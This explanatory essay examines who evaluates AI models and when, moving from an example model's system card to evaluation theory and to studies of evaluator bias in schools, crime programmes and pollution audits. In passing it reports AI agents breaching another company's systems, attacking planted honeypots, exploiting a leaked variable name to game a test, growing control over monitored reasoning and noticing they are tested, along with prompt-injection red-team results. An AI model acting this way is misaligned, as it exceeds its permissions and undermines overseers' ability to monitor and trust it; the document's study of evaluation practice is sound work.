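# Evaluator independence and timing in safety evaluations of AI models

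## What do "independent" and "formative" mean when an AI model is tested?

A safety evaluation of an AI model tests what harm the model could do, or how well its developer has guarded against that harm. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the other companies that build the most capable models test their own models. They use the results to correct a model during training, decide whether to release it, and tell customers and governments how risky it is. Outsiders, including government institutes, non-profit research groups and consulting firms, test the same models. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) describes evaluation as measuring a system's performance or impact, after which somebody has to judge the measurement against a standard such as "safe enough".

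Every evaluation therefore involves choosing who measures and judges, and when in the model's life they do it. An internal, or first-party, evaluation is one the developer runs. An external, or third-party, evaluation is one that people outside the developer run, whoever pays for it. A concurrent evaluation takes place while the developer is still training or adjusting the model, and a pre-deployment evaluation takes place before public release. These terms don't specify how much freedom the evaluator had or what the test was for.

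### From checkpoint to update

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a convenient example because the company published a long record of its tests. Most of it is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is a developer's report on a model's evaluations, published at release.

OpenAI trained Astra on large filtered datasets and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. It was the company's largest training run so far, using more than 100,000 specialised chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Training produces checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved along the way, and a team can test any of them. OpenAI tracked how much Astra could control its own chain of thought, the working text a model writes before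 it answers, which OpenAI's monitors check for signs of misbehaviour. That control grew as reinforcement learning went on. The trend is worrying, and a developer who sees it early can still change the training.

The next stage is internal use. A company's engineers often get a new model long before customers do, and they connect it to real code and machines. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI afterwards added a "blocking" alignment evaluation, which a model must pass before staff may use it. The main concern at this stage is whether the model tends to stay within the limits of its task when nobody is watching each step.

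By the time a model nears release, evaluators are measuring three things. The first is capability, the most a model can do. OpenAI's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, sets thresholds for it. Astra reached "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biology and chemistry, but was below "High" for the ability to improve AI systems.

A model's tendencies, or propensities, are what it does when nobody has asked it to do harm. OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an off-limits shortcut, called a honeypot, in the surrounding test equipment. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model used for comparison, mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning effort. Astra never did, though OpenAI points out that two planted services provide limited evidence about other situations.

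Evaluators also test a model's safeguards by attacking them. Gray Swan, a firm that develops such attacks, used 1,810 attacks in which malicious instructions are embedded in material that the model reads while working. It estimated the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts at 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

These measurements require different configurations. A configuration is the model together with its instructions, tools, settings and safeguards. *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between a model and the system around it, since a good object-recognition model does not by itself make a self-parking car safe. Changing the configuration can have a large effect on the results. In simulated office work, GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 18.8%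 of cases. The rate fell to 8.0% when OpenAI added its standard instructions on when to ask the user for confirmation. The same instructions lowered Astra's rate only from 3.4% to 3.0%.

Elicitation, evaluators' effort to get a model to show the most it can do, matters for a similar reason. OpenAI has 60 multiple-choice questions about the hands-on knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. Astra scored 63.33%, well below OpenAI's expert baseline of 80%. But the model had refused many of the questions, and its score rose to 90.00% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. For some of its most sensitive tests, OpenAI uses a "helpful-only" version of the model, which does not have the usual refusals. The company still regards all its capability scores as lower bounds.

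Testing continued after release. Within four weeks, OpenAI had corrected Astra's health scores, because the original test was misconfigured. It had also updated some of its alignment tests and added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Finding and repairing a faulty test is a small example of meta-evaluation, the evaluation of evaluations. Another example involved a protein-binding test in which the model had to pick the binders from five candidates without being told how many binders there were. Some interim checkpoints inferred that there was only one, because a variable in the test environment had "single_true" in its name. OpenAI retired the test, partly for that reason.

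A model also keeps changing after its release. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, favours testing at intervals across a model's life cycle, including after release whenever the developer adds a tool such as web search, lengthens the text the model can take in, or lets customers fine-tune it. One name can cover several versions, so the scores OpenAI publishes for its older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of developers' testing, notes that Anthropic ran the final safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same version that it released.

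### Five parts of independence

"External" means only that the evaluator is not part of the developer. Independence is freedom from the developer in money, choice of method, access, conclusions and publication. It comes in degrees, and an evaluator may have a lot of it in one of these areas and very little in another.

People usually think of independence in terms of money. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluation organisations not to belong to AI companies, do other significant business with them, or accept any payment that depends on what they find. The second condition matters in practice. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would supply it with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the developer with access close to an employee's. NPR's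 *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported that Accenture already had a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to companies. Accenture is external to Anthropic, but it has a commercial reason to keep Anthropic content.

An evaluator that refuses payment can still face some of this pressure. METR, a non-profit evaluator, takes no payment from AI companies apart from free use of their models. It has disclosed that this free use and its work on unreleased models give it an incentive to keep relations with the companies "cordial".

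At present, the developer largely chooses the evaluator. NPR found no law that makes third-party evaluation compulsory, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the broadcaster that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Under agreements of November 2026, OpenAI also approves each member of the outside teams in many cases, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Evaluators often have more freedom over the method. UK AISI, for instance, designed its own new test for Astra.

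Access covers which versions of the model an evaluator may use, how much of their workings it may see, and for how long. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, agreed with OpenAI on five business days of access to Astra but got four. SecureBio disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard according to which an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days of access and could read Astra's chain of thought on two of them.

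Developers have reasons to limit what they share with evaluators. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, treat this as a privacy problem for both sides. The developer wants to protect its model, and the evaluator wants to protect its held-out tests, which developers have neither seen nor trained against.

Access also differs from the other parts of independence. Too little access leaves an evaluator uninformed, but not necessarily biased. An evaluator that depends on the developer's goodwill for deep access may become better informed but less independent.

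An evaluation's conclusions include the finding and the decision that follows from it. The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to keep full editorial control over the finding. Apollo, an outside evaluator, used some of that freedom in the Astra card. OpenAI printed Apollo's view that the low rates of misbehaviour Apollo had measured were not substantial evidence either way, because the testing window was short and the model so often showed signs of knowing it was being tested. OpenAI itself set the thresholds and made the release decision.

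The last part is publication, since even an evaluator with sound methods and complete editorial control gives the public very little if nobody outside the developer may read the result. Some evaluators put their full reports on their own websites. The findings of others reach the public mainly through the developer's system card, which may include few details of how they got their results. People interviewed by NPR said there is no common standard for what such reports must include.

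A company can also separate some testing from development internally. An assurance evaluation is a test that a company keeps separate from the development team and uses to decide whether a model meets a standard. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual safety documentation in 2025, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the model had gone through both "development evaluations and assurance evaluations". Google employs the people who run its assurance evaluations, so they are independent of the development team but not of the company. This separation may still be useful because they are not evaluating their own work.

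### Formative and summative

Google's two labels resemble "formative" and "summative" evaluation, terms the philosopher Michael Scriven introduced in the 1960s. Formative evaluation is meant to improve something during its development, while summative evaluation is meant to judge the finished thing, for instance to decide whether to release it. Weidinger and colleagues describe similar uses in AI, writing that evaluations can guide development, which practitioners call "hill-climbing", and can also assure the public about safety.

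What makes a test good depends partly on its purpose. *Eval Factsheets* (2025), a proposed template for documenting evaluations, notes that tests meant to guide development favour speed and diagnostic detail, while tests meant to assess readiness for deployment favour caution. A developer fixing a model wants to know which kinds of request it handles badly and why. A board deciding whether to release the model can manage with less detail but needs to be able to trust the result more.

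Whether a test is formative or summative depends on how its results will be used, though formative tests often come early and summative tests late. Suppose that a team runs a battery of jailbreaks, prompts that try to get around a model's refusals, on the evening before release. The test is summative if managers will hold the model back when it fails, and formative if the team is collecting failures for the next round of safety training.

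Astra's testing did not always follow the usual order. The blocking evaluation before internal use took place well before release, but it was summative because it passed or failed a checkpoint, which was the finished product for that one decision. Evidence from after a release can be formative for the next model. OpenAI tested Astra on conversations in which users of its earlier models had flagged factual errors, and it built the honeypot test after the Hugging Face incident.

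The same test can also be formative at first and summative later. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle of tests and fixes that leads up to the release decision. The early rounds are formative and the last one is summative, even if every round uses the same questions. However, developers who have spent weeks fixing what a test revealed can no longer be sure that a better score means a safer model.

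Several classifications already separate some of these variables. *Audit Cards* (2025) distinguishes internal from external evaluations and, separately, pre-deployment from post-deployment ones. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) makes the same two distinctions but treats timing as a continuum. NIST, the US standards agency, lists the life-cycle stage and the purpose of testing as distinct factors in its outline for a future standard.

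Evaluator and purpose can combine in four ways, and all four occur. External formative evaluation is probably the rarest. For example, under a November 2026 agreement, Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will analyse OpenAI's models during training runs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the "primary audience" for this work is OpenAI's own researchers.

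| | Formative: to improve the model | Summative: to judge the model |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Google's "development evaluations" of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which a spokesperson mentioned to Fortune | The blocking alignment evaluation that OpenAI requires before staff may use a model such as Astra |
| External | Goodfire's analysis of models during OpenAI's training runs, as ITPro describes it | SecureBio's assessment of Astra's biological capabilities before release, which OpenAI reports among the evidence for its risk rating |

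The table doesn't show timing, and in practice the four combinations are not spread evenly over a model's life. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) observes that, until recently, outsiders often tested the final checkpoint shortly before public release. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that they often get 10 to 14 days' notice. Developers can test whenever they like, and Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that they are investing in internal evaluation throughout development. The industry's own account, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), describes the same order, in which internal teams first assess capabilities and safeguards, and third parties may then confirm or supplement that work.

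Most external tests have been late and most internal tests early, so a raw comparison of the two can't separate the effect of who tested from the effect of when. Suppose a developer's staff find thirty serious faults in a model over several months, and an outside team finds three in the final two weeks. The staff had more time and started before anything had been repaired, while the outsiders tested the model after the repairs. Their three faults might be hard ones that the staff could not see, or the last round of training might have introduced them, in which case the staff never had a chance to find them. We can't tell which from the counts alone. To learn whether outsiders see different things, one would have to give an inside team and an outside team the same checkpoint in the same configuration, with the same access and the same number of days. To measure the effect of timing, one would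 have the same team apply the same methods early and late.

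## What did evaluation researchers conclude about inside and outside evaluators?

Evaluation researchers have dealt with these choices since the 1960s, mostly in work on school curricula and public programmes. They began with timing. American reformers had spent millions of dollars on new textbooks and teaching methods, and evaluators waited until the books were out before comparing pupils who used them with pupils on the traditional curriculum. Johnson and Dick (2012) write in *Evaluation In Instructional Design* that some results were ambiguous, but many pupils had clearly learned very little from the new material. Lee Cronbach, Michael Scriven and others thought evaluators should have discovered this sooner. In the debate that followed, Scriven coined the terms "formative" and "summative" evaluation in 1967.

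Scriven also coined the term "meta-evaluation" for checking an evaluation. In *Meta-Evaluation Revisited*, Scriven (2009) recalls inventing it for a report to the Urban Institute, a research organisation that had commissioned evaluations of several housing projects and then could not compare them. His first article on the subject followed in 1969. It argued that inaccurate or biased reports could persuade people to buy inferior educational products and use them to the detriment of children, according to *The Metaevaluation Imperative* (Stufflebeam, 2001).

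If evaluators need evaluating, so do meta-evaluators. Scriven argues that this series need not be endless, partly because each level costs much less than the one before. A programme that costs $100,000 might spend $10,000 on its evaluation and $1,000 on a meta-evaluation, then buy dinner for whoever checks the meta-evaluation. Scriven adds that the evaluator and the meta-evaluator also judge each other.

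### Why independence wears off

Scriven's 1975 paper *Evaluation Bias and its Control*, which the *Journal of MultiDisciplinary Evaluation* reprinted in 2010, is largely about people who evaluate a project while working on its staff. Suppose such an evaluator reports in October that a reading scheme's exercises are too hard, and the team rewrites them as she suggests. By June she has shaped so much of the scheme that she is almost a co-author, and her manager asks her whether it works. If she says no, she is criticising her own work. She may also like her colleagues and want to keep her job, but she would have this problem even if she didn't.

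Scriven drew two principles from this. The first, the principle of independent feedback, is that an organisation should not depend on a unit, or on that unit's own evaluators, for all its information about how well the unit is doing. The second is that independence decays. An outsider starts with no stake in the project but gradually gains one as she attends joint meetings and the project accepts her advice, so hiring an outsider does not secure independence permanently.

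His remedies are meant to renew it. The organisation can rotate evaluators between projects, or bring in outside evaluators for short periods so that they leave before they become attached. It can also set up double reporting, in which the evaluator reports both to the project's manager and to somebody above or outside the project, which makes a bad result harder to hide.

Scriven admitted that these arrangements reduce the evaluator's access somewhat. Staff will tell a trusted colleague things they wouldn't tell a stranger, and a visitor who stays for three weeks may never learn where to look. Rotation has a similar drawback, since an evaluator may have to move on around the time she starts to understand the project.

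Daniel Stufflebeam, who directed the Evaluation Center at Western Michigan University, had raised the same worry a little earlier. In Stufflebeam (2011), *Meta-Evaluation*, a reprint of a paper from December 1974, he asks how an evaluator can stay neutral about a programme that has adopted his recommendations. He also mentions programme staff who win the evaluator's confidence and "support his ego needs". His solution relies much more on individual evaluators, who should recognise when they have lost their independent perspective and then ask for a replacement. This seems optimistic, because an evaluator who has gradually adopted the project staff's view of their work may be the last person to notice, whereas rotation and double reporting don't depend on the evaluator noticing.

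Both men were reasoning from experience of evaluation work. It would take measurements to show how quickly evaluators lose their independence, and whether those with a stake in a project do report more favorable results.

### What Stufflebeam's criteria have to do with independence

In 1974 Stufflebeam set out eleven explicit criteria for meta-evaluators to use. Four are about technical adequacy: whether the findings are true (internal validity), whether they hold for other people and conditions (external validity), whether repeating the evaluation would give the same answer (reliability), and whether competent judges would agree on the results (objectivity). Six are about usefulness: relevance, importance, scope, credibility, timeliness, and what he calls pervasiveness, which means that everyone who needs the findings receives and uses them. The last is cost-effectiveness.

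Independence isn't on the list. It matters mainly because it affects credibility, the audience's belief that the evaluator is free of bias. Stufflebeam points out that audiences often can't judge a study's technical quality, so they decide whether to trust the group that did it. They might reject a self-assessment but accept an impartial outsider's study, even if the results are the same.

He isn't quite consistent about insiders. He writes that evaluating one's own work "invariably" sacrifices objectivity and credibility, but elsewhere allows that an audience may find an internal team's self-assessment completely acceptable. The second position is easier to defend, at least for credibility, since a head teacher may trust her own staff's report on a reading scheme even if parents or a newspaper would dismiss the report.

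By 2001 Stufflebeam was mostly judging evaluations against the standards published by the Joint Committee on Standards for Educational Evaluation, a North American body. There were 30 for evaluations of programmes and 21 for evaluations of personnel, grouped under utility, feasibility, propriety and accuracy. His later checklist, *Program Evaluations Metaevaluation Checklist* (2012), gives each of the 30 programme standards ten checkpoints. An evaluation that meets two or fewer is "Poor" on that standard, and one that meets nine or ten is "Excellent". Stufflebeam recommends failing an evaluation that is Poor on certain standards, including the one that requires justified conclusions, however well it does on the rest. Choosing which standards matter most is still a judgement, and in 2001 he wrote that research on metaevaluation was too limited to give definitive advice on weighting them.

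Stufflebeam also applied Scriven's distinction to metaevaluation. A formative metaevaluation helps evaluators plan and correct a study as they do it, and a summative one helps the audience judge afterwards how much to rely on it. Either can be internal or external. He accepted that evaluators with little money may have to do much of the formative checking themselves, and thought this was better than no check.

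His cases show that an outside evaluator can be independent in some respects but not in others. In 1995 Teach for America, which trains graduates to teach in inner-city schools, commissioned him and two colleagues to examine how it assessed its trainees. Some in the teacher-education establishment were calling its programme inferior, and Teach for America wanted to show that independent experts had checked its assessments. The three had guaranteed access to the information they needed, studied trainees' portfolios and watched the assessors at work. They concluded that the assessments were creditable, but that the assessors' training was too hurried and the programme needed better evidence of trainees' effects on their pupils' learning. Under the contract, their reports went to Teach for America, which could use them as it saw fit. Of the five parts of independence, they had a good deal of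 access and freedom to reach their own conclusions, but very little control over publication.

In another case, the National Assessment Governing Board, which was setting achievement levels for a national test of American pupils, urgently wanted a summative evaluation of its work, and Stufflebeam began without a written contract. The draft offended the board, which refused to pay, and his university never received the money. This is one side's account of the dispute, but the prospect of such a refusal could lead an evaluator to soften a draft. Stufflebeam and others worked for an independent foundation, rather than for the evaluators or the programme's directors, when they reviewed an evaluation of a computer-based skills programme in New York City's schools. He thought this let them deliver unwelcome judgements without fear of losing the contract.

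### Should objectivity decide the choice?

In *A Fundamental Choice* (2004), Melissa Conley Tyler reviewed 30 texts to see how their writers chose between inside and outside evaluators. Most hardly treated it as a choice. Writers on management assumed that an organisation's own staff would do the evaluating, writers on evaluation assumed that outsiders would, and few compared the two. The writers' own jobs may partly explain this, since most evaluators, according to Scriven, work as consultants. The review is evidence of how these texts treated the choice, and it doesn't show which kind of evaluator does better work.

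She concludes that objectivity should not decide the choice between inside and outside evaluators, although perceived objectivity may. The first claim is plausible because both can be biased, since an employee may want to protect her job and a consultant may want the next contract. If neither is reliably more objective, a manager might as well choose on cost, skills and knowledge of the programme. The claim about perceived objectivity follows from Stufflebeam's point about credibility. Some readers won't believe an insider however careful she has been, and a report is of little use if its readers don't believe it.

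Scriven's 1975 argument partly supports Conley Tyler's conclusion. If independence decays, a consultant in the fifth year of a contract may be as much a co-author of the project as any employee, so being external doesn't guarantee independence. But the argument also points to a difference that the conclusion leaves out. An outsider who has just arrived had no part in the project's past decisions, whereas an insider who helped make them remains partly responsible for them, however honest she is. So objectivity still seems a good reason to choose a *new* outsider, particularly when the insider has spent months giving advice.

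Choosing an evaluator for perceived objectivity works well if the audience bases its trust on how independent the evaluator really is. If the audience only checks whether she works for a different organization, a well-known firm that depends on the client for other business could make a report more believable without making it more accurate.

In *Evaluation Independence in Organizations* (2013), Robert Picciotto, a former head of evaluation at the World Bank, avoids part of this dispute by separating where evaluators work from who controls them. An internal unit that reports to the board and has its own budget may be more independent than a consultant whom the managers under evaluation choose and pay. Google's assurance evaluators may resemble such a unit, depending on whom they report to.

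Picciotto's solution deals with pressure from managers. It does less about co-authorship, since a unit that answers to the board can still advise the same projects for years and become attached to its own advice. The organisation is also still judging itself, and a board that wants the truth about a failing department may prefer that the public not hear it. Whether an internal unit is independent enough therefore depends on who will use the evaluation to make a decision. It may be independent enough for a board deciding whether to continue a project, but a regulator would have reason to want more independence.

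### Insiders early, outsiders late

Practitioners commonly give formative work to insiders, who can cheaply provide the quick, detailed advice it needs. They commonly give summative work to outsiders because a summative judgement often has to convince people who had no part in the programme, and those people find an outsider more credible. BetterEvaluation's practitioner guide, *Decide whether the evaluation will be done by an external team*, lists familiarity with the community, the constraints and the data as advantages of insiders, and a fresh perspective and broader experience as advantages of outsiders.

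There are also too few outside evaluators. Stufflebeam predicted in 1974 that evaluation companies could never do all the evaluation that schools needed, and he thought outsiders were sometimes too threatening and too expensive. But a 1970 survey of every school district in Michigan had found that few had any capacity to evaluate themselves. Ohio State University's evaluation centre had responded to this lack of capacity by recruiting and training teachers in two districts to work on its evaluations there. The teachers then went back to staff new evaluation departments in their own districts.

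The pairing is convenient for these reasons, but outsiders can also help early on. Stufflebeam describes advising Scriven on an evaluation of an early-childhood programme in southern California. Scriven was trying out "goal-free" evaluation, in which the evaluator looks for a programme's effects without first learning its goals. For $100, Stufflebeam read the plan and warned that it would miss effects outside the classroom, such as on the playground. Scriven changed the plan, and the main effects he found were on the playground. This is only one case, and the account comes from Stufflebeam, whose advice turned out to be right. Still, the advice was useful because it came before Scriven had collected his data. In a summative review, it would have come after the study was finished.

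When Stufflebeam's team reviewed the US Marine Corps' system for evaluating personnel, the Corps set up two panels to work with the team. Stufflebeam calls the panel members the best-informed clients he ever had. But the panels included many senior officers, all of whom worked around Washington and owed their promotions to the system under review. The team had to work hard to persuade the generals that it needed to hear from Marines elsewhere.

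Outsiders can find some faults with very little access. Scriven claims that trained evaluators can often spot serious weaknesses in an evaluation's logic without any local knowledge. He would therefore put at least one evaluator on any review panel of engineers or doctors, even if that meant losing a specialist. One of Stufflebeam's reanalyses gives an example from programmes for improving reading, where the mistake was to divide each programme's cost by the number of pupils it served. Suppose a school has 500 pupils, of whom 50 read badly. One programme spends $1,000 on each of the 50, and another spends $200 on every pupil in the school. The second looks five times cheaper per pupil served, but anyone with the figures can work out, without visiting the school, that it costs $100,000 in total and the first costs $50,000.

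Other faults can only be found on site. Stufflebeam began his metaevaluation of the evaluation of Open Learning Australia, a distance-learning programme, at his desk in Michigan because the client wanted to save on travel. The plans, contracts, field notes and reports he had weren't enough, so he went to Australia and talked to the programme's students and staff and to people at conventional universities. He came away doubting that the country needed the programme and found its courses very uneven in quality. Both conclusions conflicted with the evaluation he was checking. Summative work may therefore need the kind of access that people usually associate with insiders.

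Many organisations combine inside and outside evaluators. Guidance from the Australian Treasury includes the option of a hybrid team, in which internal staff and an outside expert evaluate jointly. Stufflebeam suggested in 1974 that educators might evaluate their own work and have an external auditor check it. A joint team pools its members' knowledge, but the outsider becomes partly responsible for the result. An auditor stays separate from the evaluation but may learn less than an outsider on the team would.

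The usual pairing has its most serious problem when one person does both jobs. By Scriven's reasoning, an outsider who gives formative advice starts to become a co-author as soon as the team takes it. She may be an excellent formative evaluator and for that reason a poor choice to give the final verdict. The same would apply to an embedded evaluator at an AI company who suggests changes to a model's training and later helps judge whether the model is safe to release. Working for a separate employer protects her from some kinds of pressure, but she would still be judging a model she has already worked on.

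Scriven later recommended choosing a "smart enemy", or at least a tough rival, for meta-evaluation, because a rival has more motive to find fault and probably starts from different assumptions. The runner-up for the evaluation contract would be a good candidate. The rival first sends a draft critique to the evaluator alone, after which the evaluator may revise the evaluation and the rival may revise the critique. This exchange is formative, so even an enemy becomes a small contributor to the work. As a safeguard, Scriven says the rival's final version must go to the client intact, together with the evaluator's reply.

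## Do evaluators with a stake report better results?

Scriven and Stufflebeam argued from experience that evaluators become lenient towards projects in which they have a stake. Researchers in education, criminology and economics have since tested this. Most compared existing evaluations by people with and without a stake. One group ran an experiment that changed who chose, paid and checked outside auditors. Evaluators with a stake usually reported better results, but there are several possible reasons, and only some involve dishonesty.

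### Developers' studies of school programmes

A company that sells a reading programme to schools has an interest in evidence that the programme works. *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) compares effect sizes from the two kinds of study in the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government collection of reviewed education research. An effect size is the difference in average scores between pupils who had the programme and pupils who didn't, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary.

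Studies that a programme's developer conducted or funded found effects 1.7 times as large, on average, as independent studies of the same programme. If independent researchers found an effect of 0.20, we would expect the developer's studies to find about 0.34. Education researchers usually put typical effects between 0.25 and 0.50, according to *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019), so the programme would look fairly ordinary instead of slightly disappointing.

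Comparing studies of the same programme keeps developers from looking biased merely because their programmes are better. Wolf and colleagues also adjusted for other features of the studies, which numbered more than 150 according to the education magazine Kappan. Still, nobody had assigned the evaluators at random, and developers may have picked schools that were unusually keen on the programme. The developer group also includes both developers' own staff and outside researchers they funded. The figure of 1.7 therefore measures the effect of having a stake and doesn't show whether employees are more lenient than paid outsiders.

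Unpublished results may explain part of the difference. A government or foundation that pays for a study will expect a report even if the results are poor, but a developer can leave a disappointing report unpublished. Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that developers do this more than independent researchers. Selective publication can greatly inflate the average effect even if every study is honest. For example, if five studies of a programme find effects of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0 and -0.1, the average is 0.1, but if the developer releases only the best three, the published average is 0.2.

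In 645 evaluations of reading, mathematics and science programmes, Cheung and Slavin found effects about twice as large in published articles as in unpublished documents, according to the Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes*. This comparison isn't specific to developers, and published studies may differ from unpublished ones in other ways, but it suggests how much readers could miss by seeing only what somebody chose to publish. Wolf and colleagues recommend preregistration, in which researchers record their plans before they start, so that others can notice if a study or an outcome goes unreported.

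An evaluator can also choose a flattering comparison. A drug company might test a new medicine against a placebo when doctors want to know whether it beats the medicine they already prescribe. In education, Cheung and Slavin found larger effects in quasi-experiments, where pupils aren't randomly assigned to the programme, than in randomised experiments. Wolf has also suggested that some researchers leave out pupils who are unlikely to benefit. The evidence that evaluators choose flattering comparisons is weaker than the evidence on unpublished results, because Cheung and Slavin's finding shows that the comparison affects the result, but not that developers choose more favourable comparisons than other people do.

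### Who writes the test

There is better evidence on the choice of measure. Wolf and Harbatkin (2023) classed an outcome measure in the Clearinghouse's studies as non-independent if the programme's developer or the study's own researchers had made it. The review covered 373 studies and 1,553 effect sizes, according to the research digest EdCentral.

Gilbert and Soland (2026) report in *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes* that school programmes showed larger effects on measures developed by researchers than on independently developed ones. Within the same study, the gap was between 0.24 and 0.32 standard deviations, about as large as the whole effect of many school programmes. Differences in the quality of the studies, the pupils, or how faithfully schools had delivered the programme didn't seem to explain the gap.

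The more likely explanation is that the two kinds of test measure different things, and Wolf and Harbatkin found little overlap between them. A vocabulary programme might teach 40 words about the sea. The developer's test would ask about those 40 words, while the state's test would sample words from the whole curriculum. Pupils who had learned the 40 words would do very well on the developer's test and perhaps no better than before on the state's. Both results would be accurate, but a head teacher who wants better readers should care more about the state test result.

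The developer's test may also cover material that the comparison group was never taught. Slavin and Madden called such tests "treatment-inherent" and found much larger effects on them than on tests of material that both groups had studied. They suggested that reviews of the evidence should exclude results from treatment-inherent tests or report them separately.

An independent test is not always the right one, because a general reading test, for example, may cover so little of what a programme teaches that it misses a real improvement. Gilbert and Soland describe a trade-off between a researcher's own test, which may fit the programme too closely, and somebody else's, which may not fit it closely enough.

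They also looked for an explanation in pupils' answers to individual questions, using 54 effect sizes from 32 randomised trials. Effects were 0.14 standard deviations larger on tests the researchers had made. If a few questions that suited the programme especially well caused this gap, the programme's effect should vary a lot from question to question. It did vary more on the researchers' tests, but adjusting for this only reduced the gap to 0.12. On one vocabulary test, the effect was more than 3 standard deviations for the word "settle", compared with an average of about 0.5, even though the programme reportedly hadn't taught that word directly. Most of these comparisons were between studies, so other differences between the studies could explain some of the gap.

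### Bias or better delivery?

In 2005, criminologists pooled 300 randomised trials of programmes meant to stop individuals from committing crimes. Evaluators who had a lot of influence over how a programme ran consistently reported substantially larger effects than other evaluators. The criminologists also reviewed 50 earlier meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of many others). Twelve had tested for this pattern, and 11 of those had found it.

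Criminologists have two main explanations for why evaluators with a stake in a programme report larger effects. On the "cynical" view, they analyse its results too kindly. On the "high fidelity" view, their programmes really do work better because someone who understands the programme makes sure that staff deliver it properly. For example, a counselling scheme may work well when its inventor trains the counsellors and visits every week, but badly when a prison gets only the manual. The larger effect would then be real, but a prison service that buys the scheme without its inventor's involvement shouldn't expect it.

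Eisner (2009), in *No Effects in Independent Prevention Trials*, argued that the evidence couldn't rule out the cynical view that developers report better results because they are biased. Sherman and Strang (2009) replied in *Testing for Analysts’ Bias in Crime Prevention Experiments* that outsiders can be biased too, because showing that a popular programme fails can attract more attention than showing that it works. They also suggested that developers might get better results because they choose to work at places already likely to deliver the programme well.

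Sherman and Strang's main counterexample was their own work on restorative justice conferences, in which offenders may meet their victims. Independent evaluators analysed eight of the 12 randomised trials and found more benefit than Sherman and Strang, the developers, found in the other four. As developers, they were not neutral in this debate, but they were reporting that their own analyses had been less favourable to the conferences.

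Their account of how the trials ran is more useful than the count, because it shows how hard it can be to tell who is independent. In Canberra, Sherman told the police that he was the independent evaluator, but he and Strang also trained the whole police department in the trials' procedures and later worked to improve the programme's delivery. In Britain they had to choose one role and became the developers, while Joanna Shapland of Sheffield University became the independent evaluator. When the government asked them to comment on her draft report, Sherman suggested counting how often offenders were reconvicted as well as whether they were reconvicted at all. Shapland added this analysis, which showed 27% fewer reconvictions across seven trials.

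Counting reconvictions may well be the better method, and the decision to use it was Shapland's. But the developer's suggestion led to an important favourable result in an independent evaluation. Sherman and Strang write that almost none of these details had appeared in any report on the research. Anyone sorting published trials into "developer" and "independent" would therefore probably have misclassified some, which is a problem for every meta-analysis that relies on such labels.

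Evaluators with a stake don't always report better results. In 2012, criminologists examined 42 evaluations of policing strategies and found no link between larger effects and whether the evaluator had helped to design the strategy, monitored it or solved problems with its delivery. That kind of help is formative work. In crime studies generally, evaluators with a stake often got involved early, so the effects of independence and timing are hard to separate here too.

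### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

None of these studies assigned evaluators at random, but Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) did in a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Since 1996 Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to have an outside firm audit them every year. The auditors visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the factory's air and water, and reported to the factory and the regulator. Under the rules, auditors had to hold relevant degrees and could lose their licence for false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, a form of the rotation that Scriven recommended. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors and factories told the economists that a report could cost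 as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, far less than the measurements cost, so some auditors were probably not taking them all.

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The economists randomly put about half of them under a new system and left the others under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who audits | An outside firm | An outside firm |
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | The economists, at random |
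| Who pays | The factory, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, at a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Who checks the readings | The regulator, mostly as a formality | Engineering colleges, which measured a random 20% again on unannounced visits |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on accuracy |

The difference between the two groups comes from how much the auditors depended on the factory, together with better pay and closer checking. It can't come from whether auditors were internal or external, because all of them were external under both systems.

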